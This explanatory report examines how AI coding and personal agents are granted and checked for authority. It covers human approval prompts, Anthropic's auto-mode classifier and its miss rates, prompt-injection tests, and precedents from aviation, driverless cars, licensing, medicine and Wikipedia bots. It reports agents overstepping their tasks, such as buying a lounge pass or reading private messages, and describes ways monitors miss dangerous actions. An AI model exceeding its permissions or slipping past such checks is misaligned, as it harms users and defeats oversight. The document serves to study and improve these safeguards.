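To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

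| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Having the testers also review the 116 commands that the classifier let through would have added little, since they blocked only 6 of them.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Repetition made people worse, but limiting the number of prompts would not have solved the problem, because even early in a session they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

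The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. But knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual. Part of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, commissioned the comparison. These limitations probably can't explain a gap between 14% and 89%, but the 14% figure is not an estimate of how often an engineer would catch a bad release.

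People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They saw only 18 requests, each with a plain-language description of the action's effect.

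When coding agents ask for approval, they usually show the user the command they want to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 problem reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt included too little information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

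Yan also had another group set rules in advance, which is closer to what supporters of grant-only authority recommend. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only 39.6% of the oversteps. Of its 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision, and participants then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. In a third group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

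Yan recruited some of the rules group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The difference between the rules group and the third group was also not statistically reliable. The finding that people avoid committing themselves in advance doesn't depend on either comparison.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired. An operator who counts approvals towards an agent's track record makes that mistake.

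### Checking each action automatically

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the classifier works. Each action takes one of three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's settings narrowly allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
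3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

The classifier's first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

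None of this depends on the agent's history, so the coding agent would face the same check in session 501 as in its first. A company that doubts its agent's record, and also doubts that its engineers read every prompt, can therefore use this check instead of relying on either.

The testers' results also change the earlier calculation of when review is worth its cost. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a $2 review that catches every error is worth its cost if a failure costs more than about $335. If the review caught only 13.6% of errors, that threshold would rise to about $2,500. If it caught 89%, the threshold would be about $375, though an automatic check should cost much less than $2, which would lower the threshold.

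Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

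The two groups may also have been doing different work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers who use auto mode every day but switch out of it for their riskiest tasks. One engineer, at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if human review worked as well as auto mode. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to auto or manual mode.

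### Whether the checker is trusted on its record

Anthropic justifies the classifier by its performance in tests, so an operator who relies on it is still trusting a track record, but the classifier's rather than the agent's. That performance varies greatly with the kind of action.

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
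| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had wanted | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, tested independently | 81% |

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left open how far the agent could go, and examined 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Of the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the harder workload. The tests also used different versions of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the project.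 Even so, an operator can't assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of work will hold for another, or that an agent with a good record on edits will be reliable on deployments.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Sometimes it treated approval of a similar earlier action as permission for a new one. Supporters of grant-only authority see the same mistake in promotion by score.

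One of Anthropic's best results is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

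A checker's record still has advantages over an agent's. Researchers can safely test a classifier on thousands of dangerous actions with known right answers, whereas an agent's ordinary log may contain few dangerous situations. The classifier also has a much narrower job, and doing it well doesn't earn it more authority. But it can miss the same dangers the agent misses. In March, Anthropic's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checks.

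A better check would examine a command's effects as well as its wording. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, while in another it also deletes the source code, because a file in each project defines what the command deletes. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and gives a separate model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the copy.

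On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of cases, while six existing systems let it through in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper blocked only 1% of tasks that were identical except that the tool was harmless. The method suits the coding agent's tests and edits, but it can't rehearse a release to customers, because effects outside the sandbox can't be rolled back.

Adding more checkers can also backfire. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission, for example by withdrawing the delegation behind a refund. Two of the eight guardrails tested judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, because a refund request looks harmless whether or not anyone has authorised it.

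Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. The best model wrongly approved one. Adding a second reviewer removed that error but caused 171 requests that the rules allowed to be refused, and users who are often wrongly refused may switch the protection off. Ordinary policy software had supplied the correct answers for this test, so where a company can write a permission as an exact rule, it should let such software apply the rule and reserve models for instructions in ordinary prose.

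### Permissions that outlast their purpose

People who tire of prompts tend to grant broad permissions. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

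All of these users gave explicit permission, so their grants were valid, however broad. Least privilege fails here because every extra prompt interrupts the person who sets the limits, while an excessive permission harms them only if something goes wrong.

A permission that is narrow when someone grants it can also become too broad once the job ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals kept from earlier work can make later attacks more likely to succeed. This can happen when an agent moves to a different project, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

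Short expiry dates limit the damage but bring back approval fatigue. If the company's engineers had to sign forty receipts a day, they would soon sign without reading, while a monthly grant could last long after it was needed. The company can ease this conflict by ending a permission when the task ends or the tested code changes, instead of at a set time. It can also ask engineers to approve a plan for the day's releases and have software check each release against that plan.

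Today's products offer little of this precision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They checked whether each one required little effort from users, used formally precise rules, and enforced those rules without relying on an AI model's judgment. None of the 21 proposals fully met all three criteria. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control, but they did let users revise their permissions over time, which most of the proposals neglected.

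### When a correct refusal strands the user

Even a permission system that makes no mistakes can leave its user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and to send only the documents the application requires. It pays the deposit, which the user will lose if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and stops the process.

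The monitor has applied the rules correctly, but the user has lost the deposit and the apartment and gets only an error message. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided that keeping the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman object to the monitor making this trade-off without offering the user a choice, not to its refusal to send the data.

Bhatia and Neuman also argue that no system can verify intent the way it can verify a spending limit. Software can calculate whether a payment would exceed $500 and confirm afterwards whether it did. But whether the payment was what the user wanted has no formal definition, and the user's later feedback is a poor substitute because it depends partly on how things turned out. They therefore propose that systems report whether an action passes the rules and, separately, give an openly uncertain estimate of whether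 it matches the user's intent. They would require a higher estimate for actions that are harder to undo.

This objection is fair against anyone who calls an agent's intent verified, including supporters of signed grants. But there is less uncertainty when people write down what they permit. In 186 of the 200 cases in Jing and colleagues' study, three security experts working independently all agreed on whether the written evidence authorised an operation. Disputes about intent matter most for whatever the grant leaves out. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that nobody knows how to calibrate the estimate they propose, so an operator should use it to decide when to ask, not as proof of consent.

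The estimate becomes less useful when an agent passes work to another company. Suppose the assistant sends the letting agency's agent a score of 0.9 for how well a request matches the user's wishes, but not the conversation behind it. The agency could accept the number blindly, try to rebuild the judgment without the evidence, or ask for the conversation and invade the user's privacy. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than none if the recipient takes it at face value, because it looks like a verified fact. A score for past reliability has a similar weakness, since an agent that scored 91 under one company's weights and definition of an error may score differently under another's.

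Bhatia and Neuman propose that each capability token include a way to undo the action it permits. Database designers have long paired each step of a lengthy process with another that reverses it. Bhatia and Neuman attach the reversal to the token because an outside agent receives the token but not the user's whole plan. For example, a token that lets an agent reserve money would also include instructions for releasing it if the process fails.

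A token cannot recover a deposit that the user has already forfeited. Before stopping a process at such a point, the system should show the user what it has completed, what it can undo and what the user would lose, and let the user choose. This adds a prompt, but it would be rare and its stakes obvious, so people may read it more carefully than a routine request. The prompt fails if the user is asleep, a problem Bhatia and Neuman leave open.

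Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could create a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. If software quietly reverses most mistakes, a developer may let an agent guess more often to avoid annoying users with questions. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it in agents. They propose a lasting reputation penalty for the agent whose failure triggered the recovery, even if the recovery left no damage.

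The penalty makes an agent's track record count again in a system built on grants, but only as a reason to trust the agent less. It could also discourage the recoveries it depends on. Sato's precision score already rewards an agent for leaving its own mistakes in place, and a developer whose agent lost standing with every reversal would have a similar reason to avoid triggering one. Something outside the agent would have to decide when a recovery is due. The penalty would also have to follow the agent from one company to the next. A score alone loses its meaning in that move, so the companies would need to share the record of each failure.

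## How graduated authority has worked for aircraft, cars, people and bots

Airlines and aircraft makers already share records of failure. Each engine shutdown in flight counts towards a worldwide rate for that type of aircraft and engine, which regulators use to decide how far from an airport the type may fly. Driverless cars, new drivers, trainee doctors and the programs that edit Wikipedia also gain freedom in stages. Most of these schemes have been running for decades, so they have results to examine, unlike most schemes for AI agents.

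### Twin-engine aircraft

A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but it has to land before the second one fails, so regulators limit how many minutes it may be from a suitable airport at single-engine speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls flights beyond the basic limit ETOPS, for extended operations. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit back to 1936, when airlines had to show a landing field every 100 miles along the route. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953. The FAA then allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean from 1977, 120 minutes from 1985 and 180 minutes from 1988.

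Each of these extensions required two approvals. The manufacturer had to show that the aircraft-engine combination was reliable enough, normally after the worldwide fleet had logged at least 250,000 engine-hours. The airline then had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft. The shutdown rates below come from the current certification rule, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The experience requirements for 120 and 180 minutes come from the 1988 guidance, which the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes.

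| Minutes from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with that aircraft and engine |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.05 | 12 months |
| 180 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 330 | 0.01 | 12 months at 240 minutes |

The last row became relevant in 2011, when the FAA approved some versions of the 777 for up to 330 minutes (Boeing, 2011). Airlines first had to fly at 240 minutes for a year, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

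The manufacturer doesn't need a clean record. A type that just met the 180-minute standard would have had about five shutdowns in its 250,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer has to report the circumstances and cause of each one, and propose fixes if the rate is too high. Five explained failures are probably more useful to a regulator than a count of uneventful flights, and the same should be true of an agent's log.

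The required rate falls as the permitted distance grows because a longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail. On a ten-hour flight at the 0.02 rate, the chance that either engine shuts down is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, so both would fail on about 1 in 42 million flights. At the 0.05 rate with a two-hour diversion, the figure is about 1 in 10 million. Aircraft that met the stricter standard could therefore fly further from an airport at lower risk. But this calculation assumes the engines fail independently.

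After approval, the FAA continues to track each type's engine shutdown rate over the previous 12 months, and airlines track their own. A single shutdown can distort the rate of a small fleet. Ten aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours and keeps them above the 0.01 limit for a whole year. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns and stay below it. The FAA therefore says it won't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. It first looks at the causes, and may shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval if it finds a common fault in the airline's program. Similarly, a single failure can distort the rate an operator calculates from a few dozen agent sessions.

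An airline also can't use its full authority whenever it likes. Most approvals beyond 180 minutes cover only a named region, and the airline must plan to stay within 180 minutes where possible. Before most ETOPS flights, a trained mechanic has to check the aircraft and sign for it, even if the airline has a good twenty-year record.

Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. The FAA attributes much of this drop to the design and maintenance work that ETOPS required, which is plausible because manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to fix the causes of shutdowns. But there was no comparison group, and engines on larger aircraft improved too. The FAA thinks those engines benefited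 from ETOPS, though general progress in engine design could also explain part of the improvement.

### The 777's approval without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, when it would have no service record at all. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out five requirements to replace that record:

- Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had only required that an aircraft could survive one.
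- It had to identify what had caused shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and design those problems out.
- It had to test the new design, including 3,000 simulated flights for an engine and 1,000 test flights for a complete aircraft.
- The number and type of failures during testing had to be consistent with those of aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
- It had to fix every problem that could affect the safety of ETOPS flights and report any that appeared later.

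The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS types had appeared by then. A cycle is one flight, or the equivalent on a test stand.

Two of the seven commenters on the plan opposed approving the 777 for 180 minutes without any service experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and allowing 180 after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 for an engine with new technology. Another commenter objected that the required reliability was too high for any test program to demonstrate statistically. The FAA agreed, so it didn't set a shutdown rate for the tests. It argued that random failures had rarely been the main problem, and that most early failures came from mistakes in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could find.

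The FAA approved the first version of the 777 on 30 May 1995, about a week before its first commercial flight, from London to Washington. Flight International reported that the test aircraft had by then made eight three-hour diversions on one engine. European regulators were preparing to allow diversions of only 120 minutes. They and the FAA disagreed about how much testing could replace experience.

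The FAA's notice in the Federal Register (2003) concludes that more thorough inspections after the 3,000-cycle tests could have revealed most of the early engine problems. Inspectors had noted the condition of some parts but classed it as a minor deviation from normal, and similar parts later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA then required manufacturers to take the test engine apart completely and analyse anything abnormal. It also replaced the requirement for 1,000 test flights with a demonstration that the aircraft could handle the conditions of an ETOPS flight.

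This is the best precedent for giving an AI agent authority without a long record, but it's demanding. Boeing knew what had gone wrong on earlier aircraft, and engineers understood why engines fail. An operator can imitate the method by collecting every known way that agents have damaged production systems, testing for each one, and studying near misses as closely as failures. But the operator can't yet claim that a given number of tests would reveal 99% of the faults.

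For airlines, too, the FAA at first based ETOPS approval on years of service. Once it knew what to look for, that became one route among several. Airlines could also qualify without first building up experience on the particular aircraft and engine, if they showed that their procedures were good enough. By 2008, the FAA had granted most newer approvals this way.

### A same-day cut for the 787

A regulator can cut back an approval in a day, even if it took years to earn. On 17 April 2018 the FAA reduced how far Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines could fly from a diversion airport, from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The order took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment.

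The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains the cause. At high thrust, under certain conditions, air flowing through the engine made some blades vibrate, which could crack and eventually break them. When one engine fails, pilots normally increase the thrust of the other, and they may keep it high for hours during a long diversion. The first failure would therefore make the second more likely, whereas the calculation of 1 in 42 million assumes the two are independent.

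Ordinary flights provided little evidence about this danger because they rarely hold an engine at high thrust for so long. The FAA withdrew the longer limit from every operator of the affected engines under its authority, including any that had never had a failure. It didn't have to accuse those airlines of doing anything wrong, because their approval had always depended on the engine being as reliable as the FAA believed.

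### Driverless cars

California grants authority to driverless cars in three stages, with permits issued by its Department of Motor Vehicles. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to offer rides to the public. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

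The mileage proves little by itself, since a fleet that crashes about once every 17,000 miles could still complete 50,000 miles without a crash. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case. Few companies get through all the stages. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies had a current permit to test with a driver, but only six had ever received one to test without a driver, and only three had received one to deploy driverless cars.

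The permits also limit where the cars can go. Waymo's first permit for driverless testing, in 2018, covered parts of five towns near San Francisco, and the company said it would expand its area as it gained experience, Automotive Fleet reported. In November 2025 the DMV extended the permitted area well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, in effect leaving Waymo to decide how much of it to use. The company gave no timetable for using the new territory, and it needed a second regulator's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

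By mid-2026 Waymo had a good safety record. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. But its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones. It later resumed the rides. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day.

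On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the company's earlier fixes hadn't stopped the problem, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order covers Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports. Waymo went back to the first stage on freeways, where it could still test with a specialist behind the wheel, but stayed in the third stage on other roads, and its city rides continued.

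Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. That is a fair point about severity, but it also explains why the company's safety figure couldn't resolve the DMV's concern. The figure counts injury crashes, so a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to it. The danger to road workers will show up in the figure only after someone is hurt, and much of the record comes from city driving, which doesn't test for that danger.

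The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall than the human drivers who would replace them. Judging this would require comparing the two on freeways alone, including how often human drivers enter closed work zones. The DMV acted without that comparison, which seems reasonable after two failed rounds of fixes, particularly because the ban could remove the risk without stopping most of the service.

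After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise lost its permits and with them all its authority to run cars without a driver. The 2026 rules expressly allow the DMV to restrict a company's locations, speeds, fleet size or operation in bad weather instead. A regulator whose only penalty is to withdraw all authority may hesitate to use it over a work-zone incident in which nobody was hurt.

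California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This makes sense because the cars use much the same software, so a fault found in one city may be present in the others. Human drivers don't share faults in this way, so a taxi driver ignoring a road closure in San Francisco is no reason to suspend drivers in Miami.

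### New drivers

Graduated licensing applies the same idea to people. A learner may drive only with an adult in the car. At the intermediate stage, a new driver can drive alone but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. New Zealand adopted such a system in 1987, and every US state now has a version. The licensing agency decides mostly by fixed rules about age, time and a driving test. Some states also look at the driver's record. North Carolina requires six months without a conviction for a moving violation before it lifts the night and passenger limits. Convictions can prolong the restrictions or lead to the loss of the licence.

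The evidence that graduated licensing reduces crashes is strong. A Cochrane systematic review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found 34 studies, and crashes fell in every jurisdiction studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes with injuries. The main figures count crashes per head of population, so they include the benefit of keeping some teenagers off the road.

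The improvement has at least three possible causes. The limits keep new drivers out of dangerous situations, the slower progression gives them more practice, and the conditions for promotion may hold back the worst drivers. Only the last of these would support promoting an AI agent because of its record.

A clean record probably does little to identify safe teenage drivers, because even bad drivers rarely crash in any given six months. Suppose half of new drivers have a 3% chance of crashing in six months and the other half have a 9% chance. If only those who don't crash move up, the share of safer drivers rises from 50% to 51.6%, and the average risk falls from 6% to 5.9%. Convictions are more common than crashes, so a rule based on them would be more selective, but it would still miss most careless drivers because they don't get caught.

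The studies also suggest that most of the safety benefit comes from the limits on new drivers. McCartt, Teoh and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated Licensing Laws and Fatal Crashes of Teenage Drivers*, found that US states with laws rated "good" had a 30% lower per-capita rate of fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with laws rated "poor". Stricter limits on night driving and passengers were associated with lower rates, as was a higher licensing age.

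If promotion selected safer drivers, the benefit should last after the limits end. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) found that under the stronger programs, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when most states no longer apply the rules, and started driving with no supervised practice. A later meta-analysis for the US road safety agency found that crashes fell by 16% at age 16 and 11% at 17, with almost no effect at 18. Neither study found a lasting benefit. These are comparisons between states and periods, not randomised trials, so other differences could have affected the results.

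Drivers also improve with practice. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that new drivers' monthly crash rate in Nova Scotia fell by about 40% over their first seven months. This is a reason to be careful about copying human waiting periods in promotion schemes for AI agents. A teenager becomes a better driver during six months of supervised driving. A model whose weights and memory don't change doesn't improve over 14 weeks, although its operator may know more about it by then.

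A record can select among agents more effectively than among new drivers, because an agent can complete hundreds of sessions in the six months that make up a driver's single trial. As the earlier calculation showed, 500 clean sessions nearly rule out an agent that makes a harmful error in 1% of sessions. But for failures as rare among sessions as crashes are among drives, an agent's record would be as uninformative as a new driver's.

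### Doctors in training

Hospitals have long let trainee doctors do more as they improve, but supervisors used to decide this informally. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making the decision explicit. An *entrustable professional activity* is a unit of work, such as admitting a patient or giving a routine anaesthetic, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. His scheme has five levels of supervision, and a trainee can be at different levels for different activities. The right-hand column below applies the five levels to the coding agent.

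| Level | What the trainee may do | The same level for deploying software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Read release logs |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Deploy while an engineer watches each step |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor close by | Deploy with an engineer ready to step in |
| 4 | Act without supervision | Deploy alone |
| 5 | Supervise other trainees | Check other agents' releases |

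In these terms, the coding agent's operator is considering moving it from level 1 to level 4 for deployment because it has done well at level 2 or 3 in a different activity. A hospital wouldn't let a trainee operate alone just because the trainee had written 500 good admission notes.

Supervisors make small entrustment decisions every day, such as leaving a trainee alone with a patient. A committee normally makes the lasting ones, using observations from many people. Ten Cate and Taylor (2021), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, advise programs to write down each activity's limits, the risks if it goes wrong, the evidence needed, and how long the entrustment lasts without practice. This time limit is a form of decay, but it applies to a single skill, not to the doctor's general standing. A supervisor can also return a trainee to closer supervision at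 any time.

The decisions depend heavily on who makes them. In *A Reliability Analysis of Entrustment-Derived Workplace-Based Assessments*, Kelleher, Kinnear and colleagues (2020) analysed 166,686 entrustment ratings that 395 teachers gave to 253 internal medicine trainees in Cincinnati. At any given time, differences between raters accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings, and differences between trainees for only 19%. A typical month of ratings had a reliability of about 0.40, meaning that about 40% of the variation in trainees' averages reflected real differences between them. Three years of ratings reached only 0.63. With twice as many raters and ratings, the three-year figure would have been about 0.76, still below the 0.8 that testers often want for important decisions.

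Asking assessors how much supervision someone needs seems to work better than asking for a general grade. Weller and colleagues (2014), in *Can I leave the theatre?*, studied 338 assessments of trainee anaesthetists. Scores based on how closely the trainee needed supervising were much more reliable than conventional marks, and adjusting for the difficulty of the case made them more reliable still. A company could similarly ask reviewers whether they would have let an agent's release go out unchecked, and record how hard the release was. It should also use several reviewers, since developers, like doctors, differ in how much autonomy they would allow.

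It is less clear that getting these decisions right improves patients' care, because most of the research measures agreement between raters. In one randomised trial, Finn and colleagues (2018) had senior doctors at a Boston hospital join trainees' rounds more often. There were 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the extra supervision and 108 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trainees felt less independent and spoke less when a senior doctor was there. The trial added one form of supervision to a system that already had some, so it provides little evidence about removing supervision entirely.

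### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's rules for bots, programs that edit articles automatically, are the closest precedent for software agents. On English Wikipedia, the person who runs a bot has to describe the bot's task and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, discusses the request and usually allows a short trial, often of about 50 edits. Members and other editors inspect the results, and if they find no serious problems, the group approves the bot for that task.

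The approval doesn't extend to other work. An operator whose bot has fixed broken links for ten years must make a new request before the bot starts changing dates. The operator's history may make the volunteers more willing to agree, and they can approve simple tasks quickly, but approval isn't automatic. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must respond to complaints. Any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot at once, and the group can withdraw its approval.

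A trial of 50 clean edits is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, which would be far too high for releasing software to customers. Wikipedia can accept that rate because every edit is public and anyone can undo it in seconds. Many bots also have limits that don't depend on their record. ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism, normally won't undo the same person's edits to the same page more than once a day, so someone whose edit was removed by mistake can restore it.

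Approving each bot separately doesn't show how the bots will behave together. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, found that bots on the English Wikipedia each undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over ten years, while human editors undid one another's about three times. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-examined the data and concluded that most of these cases weren't conflicts. Often, a bot was updating links another bot had made because people had since moved or renamed a page. A simple count of reversals can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't separate conflict from maintenance. Sato's precision score lowers an agent's standing for reversing its own actions, so it could similarly penalize routine maintenance.

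The bots have been useful. When ClueBot NG went offline for several periods in 2011, people and other tools took about twice as long to remove vandalism (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013). But nobody has tested whether approving bots task by task produces better bots than some other rule would, so Wikipedia's experience shows only that the system can work on a very large site.

### How the schemes compare

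| Scheme | Scope of the authority | Main evidence | Who decides | How it can shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine aircraft | Minutes from an airport, for one airline and one type of aircraft and engine | Shutdown rates and causes, or design and testing | National regulator | By order, on the same day if necessary |
| Driverless cars | Stage of testing, area and type of road | Test miles and a safety case | State regulator | By order, for one type of road or all of them |
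| New drivers | Times of day and passengers | Time, a driving test and sometimes convictions | Licensing agency, by fixed rules | After convictions |
| Trainee doctors | One activity at one level of supervision | Observation by several supervisors | Supervisor for the day, committee for longer | On the spot |
| Wikipedia bots | One named task | A short trial on real pages | Volunteer group | Any administrator can block the bot |

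Almost all of these schemes limit authority to a particular route, road, procedure or task, so a good result in one doesn't automatically count in another. None of them uses a single trust score like the one AWS proposes. Only new drivers eventually receive a general permission, and their record plays a smaller part than in any of the other schemes.

These systems differ more in how they use evidence. Airlines and their regulators learn from failures because they investigate each one, while a licensing agency learns only whether a driver has been caught. For the Boeing 777, whose failures are rare and serious, the regulator looked for causes and tested for them. Wikipedia can rely on a small trial because a bot's mistakes do little harm.

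The people who decide whether to grant authority usually don't profit from granting it, but some have closer ties to the applicant than others. The FAA lets Boeing employees do part of the certification work, a supervisor may like a trainee or need the help, and Wikipedia's volunteers often run bots themselves. In a company that uses AI agents, the manager who approves an agent's promotion may also run the team that saves time from it. Regulators who are independent of the applicant can still disagree, as the American and European regulators did over the 777.

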